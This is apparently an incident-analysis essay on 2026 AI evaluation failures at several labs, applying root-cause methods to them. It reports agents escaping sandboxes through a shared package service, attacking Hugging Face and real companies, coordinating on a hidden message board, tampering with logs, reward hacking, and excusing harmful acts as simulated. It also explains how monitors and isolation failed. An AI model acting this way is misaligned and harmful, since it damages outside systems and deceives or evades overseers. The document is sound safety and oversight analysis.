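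Other organisations have made similar checks. METR (2026) did an initial scan of the evaluations it runs itself and reported finding no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

### One supplier, four AI labs

Anthropic could search only its own transcripts, but Irregular had other customers. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. OpenAI reported in August that a model had exploited a real website because the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta confirmed that month that Irregular was involved in its case, and in September Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) also named Google.

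*5th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target in its test shared a name with a real domain by coincidence. The same thing happened in the Opus 4.7 case. Anthropic's model also found accounts in the real company's system that other AI models had probably left there. These may have come from Anthropic's own parallel runs, but an investigator should establish whether two labs' models attacked the same company, which neither lab can do from its own transcripts.

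ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* warns against treating the summer's incidents as one escape repeated four times. The warning is right about the summer as a whole, since the models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. It is less convincing for the incidents in the tests run with Irregular, which the company attributes to a single issue.

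When labs share a contractor, one failure can expose them all. Hiring separate contractors would make a simultaneous failure much rarer but increase the chance that at least one lab is exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any contractor has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving its tests open in a given year. If four labs share a contractor, the chance that all four are exposed is 1 in 10. With four independent contractors, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one lab is exposed rises from 10% to about 34%.

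A separate check by each lab would help more. If a lab tested the isolation itself and missed an open connection 1 time in 10, its own risk would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, whichever contractor it used. The lab could not rely on the contractor's statement that the environment is sealed, because that statement could be wrong.

Sharing a contractor also meant that a warning from any one lab could have protected the others, but the labs did not use this advantage. When Anthropic notified Irregular in July, the fault had existed for at least six months, and all four labs could have found it.

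### When internet access is deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

In this case, the testers had chosen not to have an isolation barrier, so they depended on limits to what the model was allowed to do and on someone watching closely enough to stop it. An investigator would ask who approved the access, what limits they set, and how long the model acted outside them before anyone stepped in.

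The obvious remedy, keeping every test offline, could make it harder to measure some models' hacking ability. Both Lahav and the institute have argued that the best way to measure it may be to give those models controlled access to realistic online environments, Bloomberg reported. This is reasonable because a model that fails against a crude imitation of the internet might succeed against the real one, and it is better to learn that before release. Lahav's company would benefit if customers accepted this argument, but that does not make it wrong. Labs that test this way need controls that still work when models are online.

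### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes. Both external and internal testing have since resumed.

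Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the challenge can be solved.
- Tell the model what is in and out of scope, in the form of instructions.
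- Monitor the run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these because it can work regardless of why the connection is open. It could have caught the Irregular incidents and might also have limited the British one. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, although it built them in response to the incidents it had reported in July.

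The rule about instructions is a sensible small change. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the model has access. But an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may lose its effect. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

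Checking beforehand that a challenge could be solved would not have caught the problem in two of the four incidents, because the target was working when the run began and disappeared partway through. Those models needed a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command to end the task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. A reliable abort command would be easy to add, but it is not on Anthropic's list for its partners.

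The list is also vague about who does the verifying. It makes the evaluation partner responsible for probing the sandbox before a run, so the company that built the environment also inspects it. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, which might provide the missing independent check. Otherwise, the new practices add hours of careful testing for a contractor that already blames time pressure, without extending any deadline.

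## Which human decisions lay behind the Hugging Face break-in?

Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake. In OpenAI's own tests in July 2026, agents escaped closed sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service they shared, then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but several staff decisions left it possible, and some staff had seen warning signs since May.

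### Three days in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to break in and retrieve a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack through about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

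The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and they expected the scorer to check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got the flags, so they could have submitted the ones they calculated and passed.

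On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public web and shared them. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal more credentials and then to run their commands. They went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

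OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in, a day after an alarm about a separate attack on OpenAI's systems.

### Switching off the safeguards

Like Anthropic, OpenAI ran its test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

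But the agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its product models, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Neither protection has to stop a model from attacking its assigned target, so OpenAI could perhaps have kept both, after checking that they didn't lower the scores.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, ChatGPT's production instructions and software can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Both findings come from OpenAI's own early experiments, run after the break-in. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the attack, about seven agents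 would have joined instead of 700. Seven could still have done damage, since a single agent found the credentials, but they would have had far fewer discoveries to build on.

### Setting tasks that no model had solved

Most of the tasks were solvable, but 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

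Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into by the intended route. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure that its models had solved 78% of the tasks at some point. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag however the model had obtained it, so the models may have solved some of the tasks by cheating.

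OpenAI had some of this information before July. The creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's results showed which tasks its models always failed. In a similar case on 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent looked for a workaround and tried to attack the same shared service that agents exploited in July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone reviewed the unsolved tasks before the July runs.

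The agents also had very large reasoning budgets, some far larger than OpenAI's customers can use. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board. OpenAI now describes the agents' tasks as difficult ones "without a safe exit".

Leaving out the 198 tasks would have removed most of the motive for the attack. But a test of only tasks that models can already solve would not show when a new model becomes more dangerous. It would have been better to check that each task was possible and to give agents an acceptable way to stop. A working command to end the task made a large difference when Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that ExploitGym was itself a significant causal factor and that labs should retire it immediately.

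### Keeping a shared service connected

The agents needed to install software, but OpenAI did not want every sandbox to contact public websites. It gave them Artifactory, a self-hosted package store that could fetch software from the internet for them. This design was sensible because engineers had to secure one internet connection instead of thousands, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox.

The weakness was that all the agents used the same service, Artifactory. It was supposed to keep them off the internet, but its shared folders also gave them somewhere to leave messages. When agents learned to misuse it, they could reach both the internet and one another. This was a common-cause failure of two barriers that OpenAI may have thought of as separate.

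By July there was plenty of evidence against the design. Agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet on 26 May and gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's responders found the administrator compromise and took the service offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and connected a rebuilt version.

The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached a public website through the rebuilt service. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but left the underlying weakness, which was that agents trained to find flaws could reach a service with internet access. An extent-of-cause review might have identified that weakness.

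Disconnecting Artifactory would probably have prevented the break-in. On 9 July an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory. Agents might eventually have found another route, but they would have needed another flaw. OpenAI could have installed the necessary software in advance instead, though this would have been less convenient for researchers. After the incident, it removed Artifactory from this environment.

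### Deciding what to monitor

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its large training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. So the company had removed safeguards from the agents without supervising them more closely. Ordinary security monitoring was still running, but OpenAI reports no alarm during the attack on Hugging Face.

This choice is harder to defend than the missing classifiers, because a monitor that only reads would not have affected the measurement. Cost may have been a reason, since a monitor must process a lot of text, but OpenAI has not said so.

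OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it may slightly overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI tuned it during the investigation to catch this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how well the system available in early July would have done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the test continued even after the security tool's alarm on 27 June reached the right people.

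### Responding to the early signs

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. More than a month later, the leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

The most damaging claim about OpenAI's staff is that engineers saw agents exploiting the weakness and let the run continue. OpenAI's technical report mostly supports this claim for 27 June. When the on-call staff advised that the test could continue, responders already knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network.

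However, this was an earlier run, and the agents in July used different flaws in the same service. Nobody at OpenAI watched the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue. The on-call staff also seem to have missed how serious the June activity was, because OpenAI reports finding the administrator-level compromise only on 5 July. Scanning a network may also look normal in a test of hacking ability. An investigator should ask other security engineers what they would have done with the same alarm.

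Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, because later runs would have used the same service. Passing on what the responders had learned might have prevented it. On 5 July the leaders were dealing with what looked like a security flaw in one product. If they had known that agents were cooperating across tests and had been getting onto the internet since May, they would have had a much better reason to keep the tests stopped. Instead, OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July.

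OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts for this. It wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### Human failure or model failure?

Some security specialists and reporters have focused on the people involved. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

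OpenAI and METR also find causes in the agents' behaviour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. OpenAI identifies four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway. A few agents saw the same message board and refused to take part, so agents' surroundings alone did not determine their behaviour.

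An event can have many causal factors, so a causal-factor chart can include both explanations:

| Date in 2026 | People and process | Agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training share one package service, and a team sees forbidden internet access | Agents leave notes for one another and find a way online |
| 26–27 June | On-call staff advise that the test can continue | Agents take administrator control of the service |
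| 4–7 July | OpenAI repairs the known flaws and restarts the tests without chain-of-thought monitoring | Heavy use by agents brings the service down |
| 8–10 July | No alarm alerts OpenAI's staff | Agents start a new message board, find new flaws and collect credentials |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face has to stop the attack itself | About 700 agents join in |

The connected service would have done no harm if the agents had stayed within their task, and their willingness to misbehave would probably have had no effect outside OpenAI if the company had disconnected the service. A fault tree would place the agents' misbehavior and the open connection under an AND gate, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the break-in each one caused.

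People who accept this chart can still disagree about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Although the scale of the attack was new, these conditions already existed. OpenAI had selected the tasks and trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and its agents had been using a message board since May.

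People also disagree about what to fix first. Disconnecting a service works whatever the model tries to do, and engineers can check fairly easily that it is disconnected. Training models to behave better would help even where a security gap is still unknown, but it is harder to confirm that the training has worked. Training also raises questions about human decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

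METR's work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies, so its findings should not be used to clear OpenAI's staff. At OpenAI's request, Wijk and colleagues did examine whether the nature of the test had contributed, and found that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. The evidence about the other human decisions comes mainly from OpenAI, which has not published the on-call staff's reasons.

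The human explanation seems stronger for this incident. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, or at least caught it earlier, with measures it already knew how to take. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its agents, it blocked the test, cut off the shared service and initially denied all outbound network access. It didn't need a better understanding of why the agents behaved as they did to take these steps.

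### What OpenAI promised in August

The plan that OpenAI published on 26 August includes changes related to each of the five decisions:

- **Safeguards:** affected models can return to use only with restrictions on their environment, instructions and network access, as well as monitoring and review.
- **Tasks:** training will reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
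- **Shared services:** high-risk tests may not have direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific purposes. Two independent layers of network isolation will surround them, and OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace the services they can still reach.
- **Monitoring:** OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
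- **Response:** new rules will set out when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened security. When it published the plan, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The most important change is probably the rule for severe alerts. Staff can now be paged at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. After a severe alert, the burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to continue, whereas in June the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Before the *Challenger* launch and the GPT-4o update, the burden was also on the people who wanted to stop.

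The rule may still depend on what counts as a false positive. The alarm on 27 June was accurate, and the responders found the source, but they could have dismissed the alert well within 30 minutes if they had considered the scanning a normal part of a hacking test. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. The responders saw at least the unauthorised coordination in June.

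The plan is incomplete by the IAEA's standard. OpenAI has published no owners or due dates for the actions and few criteria for deciding when they are finished. Some items listed under "Changes made" were still in development in August, including the tool that would let responders halt every run of a particular test at once.

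## Can the training process be a root cause?

An inquiry into an agent's attack on a stranger's server should look for what led to the attack, just as an inquiry at a nuclear plant should look for why a valve broke. The lab's staff chose the agent's training tasks, wrote the code that scored them and approved both, and they can change all of this. A weakness in training can therefore be a root cause, if an investigator can show that it contributed to the event. Anthropic made a detailed public attempt to show this in 2026, which produced some strong suspicions and one admitted mistake.

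### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt human factors methods to agents. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one job to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools.
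- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are closest to the incident in the causal chain, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the other two groups, so an investigator who finds one still has to explain what caused it.

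One of their examples is simple enough to work through. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent built on Claude to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away. The agent made changes he had not asked for and left the computer unusable. The framework suggests these hypotheses, none of which anyone has confirmed:

| Group | Hypothesis | Records that would test it | Who has them |
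|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive error | The agent treated the connection as the start of a larger job | Its reasoning and commands, with times | Shlegeris |
| Contextual factor | The request did not say when to stop, and the account could change the system | The request and the account's permissions | Shlegeris |
| System factor (scaffolding) | The code ran risky commands without asking for approval | The code and its logs | Shlegeris |
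| System factor (training) | Training had rewarded the model for doing more than users asked | Training data, feedback and change logs | Anthropic |

Shlegeris could correct the scaffolding and the permissions himself, but he could not investigate the training. If the last hypothesis is right, everyone else using that model had the same problem.

Ezell and colleagues divide the necessary records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They want developers to keep complete logs for a default period and to extend that period when an incident needs investigating. In 2025 Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August, so if a customer's agent had been responsible, its inputs and outputs might already have been deleted.

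The framework's detailed list of system factors includes training that reinforces the wrong behaviour, but omits who reviewed the training, how much time they had and who could stop it. An investigator would need HFACS or CAST for those questions.

### Faults in the training environments

If a coding task gives full marks to any program that finishes without an error, a model can get full marks by writing a program that quits before the tests run. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the trick. The broader worry is that it learns to look for tricks. OpenAI compares this to an X-ray classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took the picture instead of the signs of disease, and so looks accurate until someone uses it at another hospital.

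Anthropic found a case of this in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments that had caused it.

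In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the software that runs the environments, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before returning to training. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use because of reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not divide it by type of fault, and a task that crashes is less worrying than one that rewards cheating. Some environments also supply much more of the training than others. The figure counts only the faults the reviewers found, and Anthropic admits they did not find them all.

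Other developers have had similar trouble. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on another model, reports that its developers audited their environments before training began but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some public environments revealed the answer, in one case through the code's saved history. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers used an agent to attack their own environments, and the agent found many exploits that their existing clean-up procedures did not cover. They patched the environments and repeated the attack until the agent found no more.

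If several competent teams miss the same kind of fault, individual reviewers are probably not the problem. A single check before launch seems too weak, because the training process searches for loopholes far longer than any reviewer can.

### An experiment with 80 faulty environments

Anthropic suspected that faults like these had contributed to its own incidents. To test whether they could, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that models had already exploited in training or that reviewers had found exploitable.

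The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several released models, and none behaved as badly.

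One simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack. The task had no honest solution, the flaws were easy to exploit, and other agents had left notes on how to attack. Anthropic reports that the deliberately mistrained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52%). Eight other Claude models, including Mythos 5, never attacked it.

The comparison with the model's earlier version is the most informative, because the two have the same history up to the experiment. But the later model differed both in having more training and in that training being faulty. To separate these effects, Anthropic could have trained another copy of the earlier model on the same 80 environments after repairing them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses this stricter design on a small scale, with 103 coding problems whose tests are wrong and control models trained on a version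 of the environment with the loopholes closed. It also repeats the training four or five times per condition, since two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently.

Another study besides Anthropic's August experiment links cheating to wider misbehaviour. *Avalon-M1* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models which learned to cheat in real coding environments also became more willing to sabotage work and fake good behaviour.

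The claim that faulty environments caused the incidents of 2026 goes much further. The experimental model trained only on faulty environments, while Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its normal mix. Mythos 5, the model behind the worst of Anthropic's incidents, did not attack in the Hugging Face simulation. Anthropic claims only that the faults may have contributed, which is about as much as the evidence supports, and says that cheating in training is not the sole cause of such behaviour.

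### How did the faults get past review?

Even if the faulty environments did contribute, "the environment rewarded cheating" is another poor place to stop the analysis, because people built that environment and let it into training.

Anthropic has partly explained this. It had already admitted that it was producing environments faster than it could vet them and that reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings. It adds that a person had to decide on every flagged environment, and that the code behind the environments had grown messy as it accumulated. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

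Anthropic has not disclosed how many warnings each reviewer handled, how many of the dismissals were wrong, or whether the reviewers had deadlines. The company plans to make the warnings more precise, which suggests there were many false alarms. If so, the reviewers were in the same position as the on-call engineer with 200 alarms, and stricter criteria will give them more work unless the monitors improve too.

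Anthropic has explained why the model cheated, why the environment allowed it and why review missed it, but it has not explained why it let the production of environments outrun review, which is the more important omission. Someone decided how fast to produce environments, and someone could presumably have slowed production before April. The month-long freeze shows that its managers took the problem seriously, but Anthropic has not said whether they now limit production to what the reviewers can handle, which would be the obvious way to stop the backlog from returning.

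Anthropic has been more open about a different decision. Besides removing bad environments, it builds "alignment environments" that teach good habits. In one type, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and does not try to get around the obstacle. While finishing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two candidates, one with a few early versions of these environments and one without. The candidate without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic normally saw between runs. Staff found that candidate much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

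Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that this was a mistake. The decision was understandable at the time. There was some weak evidence that the new environments made models lazy, and hardly any evidence that they worked. But a difference within the normal range of variation can still be real, and the staff had only a noisy measurement to weigh against a clear preference. The people who released the sycophantic GPT-4o also trusted what users liked over a vague sign of trouble.

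Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the company's change of mind, but not conclusively. The wider set was not available when staff made the decision, and Anthropic had also changed the rejected candidate's rewards to discourage unnecessary questions.

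Anthropic looked for other training causes of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. Milder forms of the reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run to 2.0% late in the run, but they should have become more common if training had been rewarding the habit.

The remaining suspicious pattern was that in about 0.025% of episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the environment was simulated. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. These tasks used mock websites and applications, so the model was right that they were simulated. Many of Anthropic's other training environments are also simulations, and the company suspects that its models may therefore assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, this was a latent condition that did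 no harm until a model reached the real internet.

### The model as a witness

An investigator can also read the model's chain of thought, which is something like a diary kept during the event. They can then cut off a copy of the transcript at any point, insert a question and read the model's response.

Interviewing the model is in some ways better than interviewing a person, because the investigator can ask the same question hundreds of times without one answer influencing the next. But each answer comes from a new run of the model reading the transcript, so it may be a plausible explanation rather than a report of what produced the action.

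Anthropic's July report said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic had based this explanation on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and withdrew it in September.

Another test makes Mythos 5's chain of thought look much less trustworthy. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but something about its situation led it to a different conclusion.

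In the January incident, Anthropic questioned the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 about the machines it was attacking. In 79% of its answers the model said that they had been built for the exercise, and in 21% that they were real systems whose owners were taking part. It never said that they belonged to unrelated outsiders (0%), and it always claimed to be authorised. (This 79% has nothing to do with the figure for Mythos 5.)

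The possibility came up three times in the model's chain of thought, once with the remark that the machines could be random ones in the cloud. An investigator who had only the model's answers would conclude that it never came up. Neither source is complete, so the investigator has to compare them, just as they would compare a person's statement with that person's emails.

Small changes in the questions also changed the models' answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic told it the answer would be a private note. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When the questioner then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

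The concession may not be reliable, because the follow-up was a leading question and a model that tends to agree with people might concede whether or not it had ever considered the matter. Good interviewers avoid leading questions with human witnesses for the same reason.

Training can damage this evidence before an incident happens. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intentions. Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought was therefore worse than an ordinary bug, because it may have made the models harder to investigate. Logs also need checking, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to tamper with them.

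Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 mentioned a simulation, the tools picked up a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic gives this result little weight because the tools can produce false output.

### Replaying the incident

Replay lets an investigator look for causes without relying on testimony. The investigator returns to a chosen point in the transcript, changes one thing, and runs the model from there many times. If the bad action becomes much rarer, the thing that changed was probably a causal factor. This is a form of change analysis that uses an experiment instead of a comparison with an earlier, successful job.

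The Opus 4.7 case shows how well this can work. Anthropic tested two explanations for the attack on a real company, which were that the model didn't realise that the company was real or that it thought it had permission:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | about 67% |
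| A banner saying that access was not permitted | about 23%, mostly just reading pages |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A sign about permission made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none. The missing statement of scope was therefore a causal factor that people could easily have corrected.

The result for Mythos 5 was more worrying. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with uploading the malicious package in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. So the model's stated belief in a simulation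 does not explain its behaviour well.

Replaying a run can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, allowing up to ten further actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. An investigator who relied on the original run alone would have overestimated the model's judgement.

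The same caution applies when replays show no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 clean runs rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but nothing lower. This upper limit is roughly 14% for 20 clean runs and 0.3% for 1,000, and can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of runs. If a lab relied on 100 clean runs and then started 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July, a true rate of 3% would lead to about 36 failures.

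The runs also have to be independent, but replays from one point in a transcript are independent only in a narrow sense, because they share the same history. A hundred of them can measure the model's behaviour at that point quite precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in another incident. If the model has already acted harmfully in that history, it is more likely to keep doing so. In Anthropic's longer replays, another model also had to simulate the outside systems' responses.

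An ordinary replay also cannot identify a cause in training, because every replay uses the already trained model. To test a training cause, the lab has to retrain the model without the suspect material, which researchers call an ablation. The Decoder reports that METR considers ablations helpful for the most thorough investigations. METR also wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and to interview staff. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which is far too short to retrain and test a large model.

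Investigators could test how reliable these methods are on a case with a known answer. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know about it to investigate. A lab could similarly plant a fault in a training environment and count how often investigators found it and how often they blamed something else.

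### A person or a component?

In *AI Mistakes*, Paradies (2025) suggests investigating AI errors the same way as human errors. He writes for TapRooT, which sells a method for analysing human error, and the article ends by advertising its courses, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His best argument is that companies respond to a person's mistake with discipline, more training or another rule, and these fixes often fail because the conditions behind the mistake remain. Companies respond to a model's mistake by retraining it or adding a rule, which could fail for the same reason.

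Investigators could instead treat the model as a component that did not meet its specification. They would then ask who designed it, who tested it and which other products have the same defect. Ezell and colleagues take a position in between. They use terms such as "understanding" and "decision-making" to classify errors, but don't assume that an agent has anything like a human mind.

The human approach is useful for finding contextual factors. For Opus 4.7, it was right to test whether clearer instructions improved its behaviour, a test that would make no sense for a valve. Investigators can also apply the substitution test literally, by putting other models in the same position. At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package, it held back in about 23% of Anthropic's replays. Two other Claude models held back every time, two more did so in about 80 to 85% of replays,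 and most of the remaining four in 53 to 67%. At the point where the research model moved from its target to the target's neighbours, it and two of the other models almost never held back. These results suggest that the situation explains more of the research model's behaviour than of Mythos 5's, and that more of Mythos 5's behaviour comes from something particular to that model.

The analogy with people fails at the next step. An investigator may consider whether a person who did worse than their peers would have done was reckless, but when a model does worse, the difference comes from how the lab made it, so the investigator has to examine the lab's work. The component approach is better here. It also naturally leads investigators to check every copy of the model and every other model trained in the same environments, whereas an investigator of human error might stop at one individual.

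Retraining is also a stronger remedy for a model than for a person, because it changes every copy and the lab can test the result before using it. But retraining corrects only that model. If the review of training environments is still too slow, the next model will learn from any flawed environments that get through.

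## How do AI labs differ from the plants and cockpits the methods were built for?

Root cause analysis developed in industries where equipment changes slowly and engineers document it thoroughly. After a pump fails at a nuclear plant, an investigator can look up how it should have behaved, who was qualified to run it and when it was last modified. At an AI lab, some of those records never existed, and the system may have changed several times since the event. The methods are still useful there, but several of their assumptions don't hold and need replacing.

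### Eight assumptions that fail

The adaptations in the last column are suggestions, and labs have published little evidence on whether they work.

| Condition | What the methods assume | What differs at a lab | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved design and procedures | A written standard to compare the event with | Training produces the model's behaviour, and much of the work is too new to have a procedure | Write down before each run what must be true, and check it |
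| Control of changes | Few changes, with a review and a record of each | Many teams change code, data, instructions and servers | Keep one log of all changes, including routine ones |
| Operators | Trained, licensed people at the controls | No licence exists, and agents do some of the work | Name the person who can stop each activity, and hold drills |
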